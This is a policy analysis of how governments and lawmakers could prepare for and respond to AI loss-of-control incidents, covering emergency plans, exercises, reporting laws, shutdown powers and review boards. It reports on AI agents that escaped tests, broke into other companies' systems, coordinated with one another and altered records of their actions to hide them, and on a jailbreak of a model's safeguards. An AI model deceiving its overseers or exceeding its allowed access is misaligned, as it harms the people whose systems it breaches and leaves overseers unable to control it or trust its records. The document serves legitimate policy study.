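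This partly answers the objection that planning is pointless because nobody could respond to a superintelligent system. But a power station's off switch still depends on someone being willing to use it, and the AI might deceive or persuade that person. Gruetzemacher accepts that persuasion would remain a risk and that listing every necessary safeguard would take a great deal of expert work.

The other kind of resilience makes drastic containment less harmful, through measures such as food reserves, backup power and reliable supplies of medicine. If preparation halved the cost of the network shutdown above to $25 billion, the shutdown would be worthwhile at a 2.5% chance of disaster instead of 5%. Officials would then be more willing to act in time, but they would also raise more false alarms. At a 2.5% chance of disaster, 39 out of 40 shutdowns would prove unnecessary, and few governments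 would stay in office after the second or third.

Gruetzemacher argues that visible preparation could even deter an AI from trying to take control. This assumes the AI weighs its chances of success and believes people would carry out their threats. No government should count on this deterrence, but the other benefits of preparation don't depend on it.

### Who would take charge

In RAND's recommendations, developers, AI safety institutes and the relevant government departments share the job of coordination. All of them need to be involved, but in an emergency one has to lead.

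CNAS's *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025) goes further, recommending that the United States set up an AI national security working group led jointly by the White House's science office and the National Security Council, the president's forum for security decisions. The White House would prepare contingency plans for particular AI risks so that it could act quickly, and the group would report regularly to Congress. CNAS also recommends regular exercises with companies and non-profits, a standing process for learning from incidents, and talks with other countries, including adversaries, on emergency response.

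Talking to adversaries makes sense during a loss of control because an AI agent that breaks into a foreign military network could look like an attack by a state. A message through an existing channel might prevent retaliation, but only if the other side has some reason to believe it.

CNAS separately wants CAISI, NIST's AI centre, to be the lead agency on AI risks. Having CAISI supply the expertise while the White House makes policy seems reasonable in ordinary times, but in an emergency it could leave three bodies each thinking another is in charge. The contingency plans should name one official who can act first, and a deputy.

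The White House's 2025 action plan called for better incident response, but The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, points out that no federal plan covers a system crossing a dangerous capability threshold. The group notes that California, New York and the European Union have all adopted reporting requirements, "but reporting is not response". It also says that no US agency can verify where the most powerful AI chips are or what is running on them.

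The criticism is fair when applied to loss of control. CISA and the FBI can respond to an AI's intrusion as they would to any other, and the October practices cover how developers can stop their own agents. Neither arrangement specifies whom a federal official should call, or what to switch off, if the developer has lost control and the AI is running on other companies' computers. Ordering a national shutdown would also require statutory authority.

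### Countries with plans or exercises

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) compared the readiness of 24 countries, using public information up to 31 August 2026. Most of them are better at watching for trouble than at dealing with it:

| Arrangement | Countries where it is relatively stable |
|---|---|
| Monitoring for signs of risk | About two-thirds |
| Incident response, recovery and review | About 40% |
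| Cross-border warnings and joint exercises | Fewer than 30% |
| Reporting of incidents and near-misses | About a quarter |

Of the 24 countries assessed, the 13 high-income ones were better prepared overall. The figures probably overstate readiness for loss of control, because a country can have a sound procedure for ordinary AI incidents without having considered that scenario. They could also understate it, since the assessment excludes military uses of AI and can't count secret plans. The World Internet Conference warns against treating the results as a ranking.

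According to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside natural disasters and other emergencies. In September 2025, a Chinese standards committee followed with a guide to emergency response for generative AI services. Including AI incidents in the national plan should make it easier to mobilise officials, but it doesn't show that they have rehearsed what to do.

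Senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France have rehearsed responding to an AI crisis. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes the sessions, which RAND Europe developed with Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute. In each country, 15 to 20 officials played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, an invented model with government backing, for cyberattacks on a huge scale. In the second round, a competitor released an equally capable model with few safeguards that anyone could download, so the government could no longer solve the problem by pressuring FlowGPT's developer.

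The officials lost time debating whether they faced a national crisis, which supports RAND's call for thresholds. They had to rely on the developer's account of its own model, and they could not act without admitting that the state had backed the wrong product. Shamir and colleagues report that participants wanted independent technical experts, reviews of which systems were most exposed, and agreements with allies that could take effect quickly.

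These exercises were about criminals misusing AI, so they tested only part of what a loss of control would require. With a runaway system, there may be no one for the police to arrest. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a closer test in the United States, in which RAND put a scenario called "Robot Insurgency" to a simulated National Security Council committee four times. The exercise was RAND's own and doesn't show that the real council has a plan.

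### Special plans or general ones

Supporters of special plans argue that governments routinely prepare for events whose timing and details they can't predict. Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) base this case on counter-terrorism, cybersecurity and pandemic planning, and include loss of control among their scenarios. CNAS adds that waiting for conclusive evidence is dangerous because effective measures take time to develop. It also warns that a disaster could turn the public against AI, as Three Mile Island and Chernobyl did with nuclear power.

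The opposing view is that nobody knows what a loss of control would look like, so a detailed plan for one would mostly be guesswork. CNAS itself says that the United States can't afford policies "built solely on speculative fears". On this view, governments should instead spend the money on plans that would work for many kinds of emergency. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) argues for general resilience and risk management as core parts of national AI strategy. Chatham House, a British policy institute, suggests extending existing crisis arrangements, such as those of the Financial Stability Board, to shocks involving AI.

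The scenarios are less speculative than they were when RAND wrote about them. In the 2026 breaches, agents escaped from tests, coordinated with one another and hid some of what they had done. The law firm Trowers & Hamlins reports that CLTR searched more than 180,000 transcripts posted on X and found nearly 700 incidents related to scheming, in which an AI covertly pursues aims its users don't share. People tend to post striking examples, so the count is weak evidence of how common scheming is, but it shows that scheming happens outside laboratories. The House of Lords Library notes that the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, has also warned of future autonomous systems that "may evade human oversight and control".

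None of this amounts to an unstoppable catastrophe. In the Hugging Face case, people regained control through fairly ordinary measures such as cutting off access, ending the test and rebuilding the servers. That is evidence for the general plans, and it makes the more extreme parts of Gruetzemacher's ladder seem unlikely.

General emergency plans would also handle most of the consequences of a loss of control. A hospital without electricity needs the same generators whether a storm or an AI caused the blackout. But these plans are much less effective at dealing with the cause, as OpenAI's largely conventional response on 5 July showed. They are also unlikely to list which companies are running copies of a model, or who at each company can stop it at any hour.

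The argument that planning is cheap holds for only some proposals. If an exercise like the European ones lasts a day, it takes at most 20 working days of senior officials' time, plus the organisers' work. Compiling a list of contacts takes even less time. Redesigning the controls of robots and power stations would not be cheap, and Gruetzemacher seems optimistic about who would pay in calling resilience "politically tractable".

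Governments could therefore add a short AI annex to their existing emergency plans. It would name the official in charge, set a provisional threshold for an emergency, list contacts at developers and data centres, and record how long essential services can run without their AI systems. An exercise could then test the annex with a scenario in which a developer has lost control of its model. This would cost little, and even if a loss of control never happens, the contacts would be useful in smaller incidents, as Australia's experience with OpenAI's email suggests.

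The more expensive a measure is, the stronger the case for it must be. Food reserves and backup power are the easiest to justify because they would also help in a war, a pandemic or a severe storm. Preparations to cut off networks or electricity across a whole country are much harder to justify in this way because few other emergencies would call for them. A mistaken or malicious order to use them could also cause a disaster.

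## Laws and bills on reporting, review and shutdown

American agencies have mostly issued advice on AI incidents. The binding rules come mainly from states. California already requires AI developers to report serious incidents, and New York will require this from 1 January 2027. Congress passed a reporting law for critical infrastructure in 2022, but its requirements will not take effect until CISA finishes the rule implementing them.

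Members of Congress have also proposed bills on reporting, shutdown and review, but none has become law. Any bill that hasn't passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse when the current Congress ends.

### Duties to report

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. A developer of frontier models has 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's emergency services office. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. The law lists four kinds of incident:

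- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. Such a risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.
- The developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. This doesn't apply if a test was designed to bring out the behaviour.

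Three of the four items don't require an intruder, but the thresholds are high. Nobody appears to have been hurt in the Hugging Face breach, so only the fourth item could have required OpenAI to report it. The agents altered records of their own actions, and the test was designed to bring out hacking rather than deception. But OpenAI itself would have judged whether catastrophic risk had materially increased.

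In July 2025, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, announced the amendments that turned California's SB 53 into a transparency law. The law took effect less than six months later.

New York's RAISE Act shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Lawmakers modelled the final version on California's law, so the triggers for reporting should be similar.

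CIRCIA, the federal law for critical infrastructure, instead requires the victim to report. Poireault (2026) explains in *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* that organisations will have 72 hours to report an incident to CISA and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. One expert estimates that about 316,000 organisations will have to comply, including 72,000 defence contractors and subcontractors. CISA missed its legal deadline of October 2025 for the final rule and a later target of May 2026, and the rule does not appear to have come out yet.

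CISA's 2024 draft may not cover an AI failure with no intruder. It applies to substantial cyber incidents "regardless of cause", but an incident must also jeopardise a system or its information "without lawful authority". The same phrase makes the general federal definition hard to apply to an AI agent with a valid password.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a bill by Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas, is the closest of the four to the AI incidents of 2026. A developer would have seven days to report to the Commerce Department once it knew, or reasonably believed, that any of these had occurred:

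- a model's attempt to evade oversight, deceive its operators, resist shutdown or gain unauthorised access;
- theft of model weights, a credible attempt at theft, or signs that a model is trying to copy its own weights out;
- the discovery that a model could seriously help with cyberattacks, or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons;
- evidence that a model can, unprompted, greatly speed up AI research, if the developer believes this has serious security implications;
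- a near-miss that only luck, or someone else's action, prevented from becoming one of the above and posing a serious risk.

Commerce could add other events by regulation, and would have to require faster reports where serious harm was imminent or continuing. The bill exempts behaviour that appears solely because a test was designed to elicit it, but only if the model isn't in production use and the behaviour doesn't indicate what the model would do in production. OpenAI's test was meant to elicit hacking inside a closed environment. An attack on a real company went well beyond that, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the attack.

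| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | CIRCIA | AI Incident Reporting Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status in early December 2026 | In force | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Law, but the final rule is pending | Bill |
| Who reports | Frontier developers | Large frontier developers | Victims in critical infrastructure | Developers that Commerce designates |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 7 days |
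| Does it cover an incident with no intruder? | Yes, if the consequences or risks are grave | Probably the same as SB 53 | Unclear | Yes, if the model evades control or shows a listed capability |

LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026) shows that Moran's bill, H.R. 9477, went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 25 June with no cosponsors. It seems to have gone no further.

Together, these four laws and bills still leave a gap for plain malfunctions. Suppose an electricity company's AI agent misreads a sensor and, using a valid password, cuts power to 40,000 homes for a day. Nobody is hurt, and the agent hides nothing. SB 53 wouldn't apply, and the RAISE Act probably wouldn't either. The House bill is about models that evade control or have dangerous abilities, and this agent only made a mistake. The company's lawyers could argue that CIRCIA doesn't apply because the agent had lawful authority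 to use the controls. The outage might therefore never enter an official record of AI incidents.

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents. These include malfunctions that lead to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Providers normally have up to 15 days to report, but only two days for an infrastructure disruption. A day-long power outage might not qualify, because the disruption has to be irreversible.

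An amendment delayed most of the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 or August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026). Companies that make the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents without undue delay.

The Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a ministry or a private contractor runs them. The reporting duty would therefore not cover an intelligence agency's image-ranking model, however serious the failure. Because the exception is limited to exclusive use, if a company sells the same system to hospitals and armies, the Act still covers its civilian use.

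None of the American measures would directly have fixed the worst delay in the Medicare case. OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August but did not email Services Australia until 10 September. If the event had counted as reportable, New York's deadline would have expired on 15 August, the House bill's on 19 August and California's on 27 August, but all three reports would have gone to American officials. None of the measures requires a developer to notify the organisation its agent broke into. Moran's bill would let Commerce use a report to reduce risks to national security or public safety in the United States, but an Australian agency would have depended on someone passing the information on. One added sentence requiring prompt notice to known victims would improve any of these measures.

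Congress could also weaken the state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan that would have overridden state AI laws for three years. In July, Trahan's FRONTIER Act narrowed the preemption to state laws on transparency, audits and incident reporting. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the July version, it would still have displaced SB 53, the RAISE Act and an Illinois law. The commentary called this "a bold bet" because the federal replacement might not survive in court.

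Trahan has since revised the bill. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), neither the new version nor the two other major federal proposals would override stronger state laws. One of the other two is the SAFE AI Act, which Rep. Sara Jacobs' office released only as an outline on 19 November (*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

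### The power to order a shutdown

Apollo Research's proposal for 24-hour reporting left it unclear whether an agency could make a company switch a model off. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Moran and Representative Ted Lieu of California introduced on 23 July, would settle that. It covers companies that offer a model to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it, where the model took more than $100 million of computing power to develop. These companies would have to be able to cut off users, stop a model from running and shut it down. An emergency order would work as follows:

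1. The secretary of homeland security, acting through CISA's director, determines that a "covered incident" has occurred. The secretary must first consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence.
2. The secretary orders the company to take proportionate action, which could range from suspending one account to shutting the model down.
3. The company complies as soon as practicable. It preserves the model's weights and records, warns users where it can, and confirms that it has acted. CISA then checks, if necessary by inspecting the site.
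4. The company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force meanwhile. If the secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request fails. The company can also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order.

Fines could reach $2 million a day for ordinary violations, such as having no working shutdown mechanism, and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. The larger fine would ruin a company that only just qualifies, with about $1.4 million in daily revenue from its model. A company with revenue of $50 billion a year, or about $137 million a day, could lose less money by paying the fine than by obeying. The department could also ask the attorney general to seek a court order, which would probably matter more to the largest developers than the fine.

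Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported that CISA would decide which companies, models and incidents the law covers. The text gives CISA the job of updating the definitions of companies and models, but it defines a covered incident itself. Any of these would count:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut a model down;
- unintended conduct by a model that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million in economic damage;
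- a model's concealment of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The definition does not require an intruder, and only the second item requires harm. The fourth item is much broader than RAND's definition of loss of control, which mentions potentially catastrophic consequences. Read literally, the item could apply to a shopping assistant that starts trying to maximise its own sales commissions. The word "proportionate" is the only protection against an excessive response to such a case.

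In another respect the definition is too narrow, because it excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a structured test. The bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment but sets no such limit on "other structured testing", which weakens any argument that the exclusion should end when the agents leave the test environment. The text is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the attack, so its drafters probably didn't have the breach in mind. The sponsors used the breach to argue for the bill, so they should make sure the bill covers it. Moran's reporting bill has a better exemption, because it depends on what the test was designed to elicit.

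The bill also doesn't address some practical problems with switching off a widely used model. CISA must consider the danger to critical infrastructure when it writes the general rules, but the bill doesn't explicitly require the secretary to do so before issuing an emergency order. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) reports concerns about whether businesses could keep operating. The secretary doesn't have to consult the Pentagon either, although troops may depend on the model and NSPM-11 directs agencies to ensure that suppliers can't disable such systems.

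The bill is better at preserving evidence. The company has to keep the weights and records, so investigators could still study the model afterwards. The bill also suggests intermediate steps, such as slowing a model down, removing one of its abilities or returning to an earlier version, which are more useful than a choice between on and off. However, an order would do little about copies that other people have already downloaded.

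### Export controls as a substitute

The government has already taken two models out of use without a shutdown law. In June 2026, the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said the government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, letting the model find software vulnerabilities and show how to exploit them.

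The controls barred only foreign nationals. But Roll Call reports that Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. Commerce lifted the controls later in the month, and Anthropic restored access to the models.

This was a fast emergency measure, but it also cut off law-abiding Americans whom the order didn't mention, including some who may have been using the models for defence. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Top House cyber lawmaker plans to introduce DHS overhaul bill*, reports that Representative Delia Ramirez planned to ask how such controls would affect government agencies' access to advanced models.

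The case strengthens the argument for a dedicated law, even for people who distrust shutdown powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts decisions made under it from the judicial review that applies to most agency actions. The Kill Switch Act would require the government to find that a defined incident had occurred and to report to Congress, and it would allow challenges in court. The weakness in Fable 5's safeguards would probably not have justified an emergency order under the bill, because a jailbreak found by researchers is not a covered incident. But the bill wouldn't remove the export control power, so an administration that disliked the bill's limits could still use export controls instead.

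Both powers also worry other countries. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) notes that governments have become wary of Washington's apparent control over models used worldwide. It cites a Reuters report that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had asked diplomats to push back on talk of an American "kill switch". A day later, two members of Congress introduced a bill with those words in its title, which made that message harder to deliver. Allies whose hospitals or armed forces rely on an American model have good reason to want advance notice of an order, but the bill doesn't guarantee it.

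### Boards to learn from incidents

Reports and emergency orders deal with single events, but the United States has also had a body for drawing wider lessons from cyber incidents, the Cyber Safety Review Board. The Hill's *Torres pushes for cyber security reform after Crowdstrike meltdown* explains that President Biden created it by executive order and modelled it on the board that investigates transport accidents. Its members were officials and private experts. Its best-known review, in 2024, found that Microsoft could have prevented a Chinese intrusion into government email accounts and criticised the company's security culture.

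The Cyber Safety Review Board had no basis in statute and couldn't compel anyone to testify. DHS's *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2023) would have established it in law, but Congress never passed it. In January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed the board's members while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone companies, which shows that a board created only by executive order can be shut down during an investigation.

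The case for a permanent board rests on accidents as well as attacks. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled computers at airlines, banks and hospitals around the world. MeriTalk reported that Representative Ritchie Torres wanted an automatic federal investigation of any major cyber event, "be it an attack or an accident". When an AI agent breaks into a system without being told to, the victim sees an attack and the developer sees something closer to an accident, so a board that could investigate only attacks or only accidents would be poorly suited to such incidents.

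Two bills would revive the idea of a review board. In September, Senator Ed Markey proposed a federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks and failures of oversight at companies such as OpenAI (Johnson, 2026, *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*). In November, a bipartisan group proposed a board to review both cyber and AI incidents (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*). Lawmakers also proposed safeguards for the government's own AI agents and closer coordination between CISA and technology providers.

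The November bill's wider scope is an advantage because investigators often won't know at the start whether AI caused a failure. Neither bill appears to have advanced. To improve on the earlier board, a new one would need the power to demand documents, protection against sudden dismissal, and members who don't work for the companies under investigation. The new board would also need to choose its own questions, unlike the outside investigators to whom OpenAI gave a limited remit after the Hugging Face breach.

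### The White House accord and CISA's absence

The Trump administration has preferred voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the president. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to these deadlines.

| Deadline | Commitment |
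|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| 31 January 2027 | Minimum standards for internal controls are due |

The White House announced the dates on 3 December, which gave the companies four weeks to find an auditor. The auditors are due to start before the standards exist. They could spend the first month learning how each company works, but a company might use that month to settle on an undemanding audit. The accord is voluntary, so a company that missed a deadline would risk displeasing the president but would not be fined. That risk may be a strong incentive for companies that sell to the government, but a future president could ignore the accord.

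The Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, oversees this work. Trump assigned it to coordinate the government's dealings with infrastructure operators, AI companies and civil society, according to *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026).

CISA normally does much of that work with infrastructure operators, but the White House has left it out of public discussions of the task force. *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reports experts' warnings that the group could struggle without CISA. They seem right. An intelligence director can collect intelligence on foreign attackers, but a water company that needs help at night is more likely to know how to reach CISA. Operators may also hesitate to describe their weaknesses to an intelligence official.

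Leaving CISA out also conflicts with the rest of federal policy. CISA helped write the October practices for agents, will receive the CIRCIA reports, and would carry out shutdown orders under the Kill Switch Act. Without CISA on the task force, the people setting policy may not hear what responders are learning. CISA also already works on a problem that Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds raised in November, when they wrote to Clayton to ask for a national effort against AI-enabled attacks. They warned that testing and installing fixes can take weeks or months across connected systems, according to *Lawmakers call on White House to develop defensive AI cyber systems* (Greig and Smalley, 2026).

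### Whether new duties are needed

Opponents of new rules say that the government should first use existing laws. At a House hearing on 2 December, Representative Eric Burlison asked where existing law was inadequate and doubted the value of a regulation that takes two or three years to write. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy non-profit, argued that the breaches came from human decisions. In his view, people designed the test environments and issued the credentials, so the law can hold them to a standard of reasonable care (Johnson, 2026, *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*).

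Burlison's worry about delay has some support. More than four years after Congress passed CIRCIA, no one has had to file a report under it. But a legislature can act much faster when it puts the triggers in the law, as California did, instead of leaving them to an agency.

Chilson is right that people were responsible, but existing law works badly when nobody knows what happened. The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires intent to access a computer without authorisation, and in many of the 2026 cases no person asked the agent to break in. A victim could sue for negligence, but only after learning of the intrusion, and Anthropic's three victims hadn't noticed the intrusions. This is the best argument for mandatory reporting, because reports give people the information they need to use the other laws. At the hearing, Morgan Plummer of the advocacy group Americans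 for Responsible Innovation called for serious incident reports, tests before release and access for independent evaluators.

Over-reporting is a danger, particularly under Moran's bill. If a company conducts a billion runs a year and one in a million shows a model trying to get around a safeguard, the company would have to file 1,000 reports a year, or almost three a day. Reports on dangerous capabilities would add to that number, because every new frontier model may be good enough at hacking to qualify. Commerce could ask for monthly summaries of minor attempts and require seven-day reports only when a model succeeded, affected an outsider or persistently hid what it was doing. SB 53 has the opposite problem, because its thresholds will leave the emergency office with almost no reports, and officials could learn about a pattern only after somebody is hurt.

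Industry groups have also objected to sharing so much information. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes criticism of the June draft's "aggressive auditing regime and data-sharing requirements". Moran's bill addresses much of this concern by exempting reports from freedom-of-information requests, keeping them out of lawsuits against the company that filed them, and barring governments from using them to regulate that company. Officials may still use the reports to respond to a danger, and victims can still sue using other evidence.

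These rules protect a company from legal action, but they don't protect the reports from foreign spies, who would want to read them. Commerce should store the most sensitive details on classified systems and ask for no more technical detail than it needs. The bill would also require Commerce to inform ten congressional leaders and committee chairs about the most urgent reports within 48 hours. Congress should know about these events, but a short briefing would be safer than copies of the reports.

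Shutdown powers carry a greater risk of abuse because an order takes effect before anyone outside the government has reviewed it. A secretary could threaten a shutdown to punish a company for criticising the president, or to help a competitor. The Kill Switch Act defines loss of control broadly enough to give the secretary an excuse, and its orders don't expire. Congress could reduce the danger by making each order expire after seven days unless a judge extends it. A week is long enough to contain most incidents, and judges already decide urgent cases faster than that.

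It would make sense to pass a reporting law before a shutdown law, because a mistaken report takes up some of a company's staff time, while a mistaken shutdown could stop work at thousands of organisations. Reports would also show how often a shutdown power might be needed, which nobody can estimate well now.

Democrats will control the House from January and have promised investigations and new rules. Smalley (2026) reports in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* that seven of the 26 founding members of a new House group on AI safety are Republicans, and that Moran is one of its chairs. The White House still opposes regulating AI, so a bill would probably become law only if the president changed position or enough Republicans voted to override a veto.
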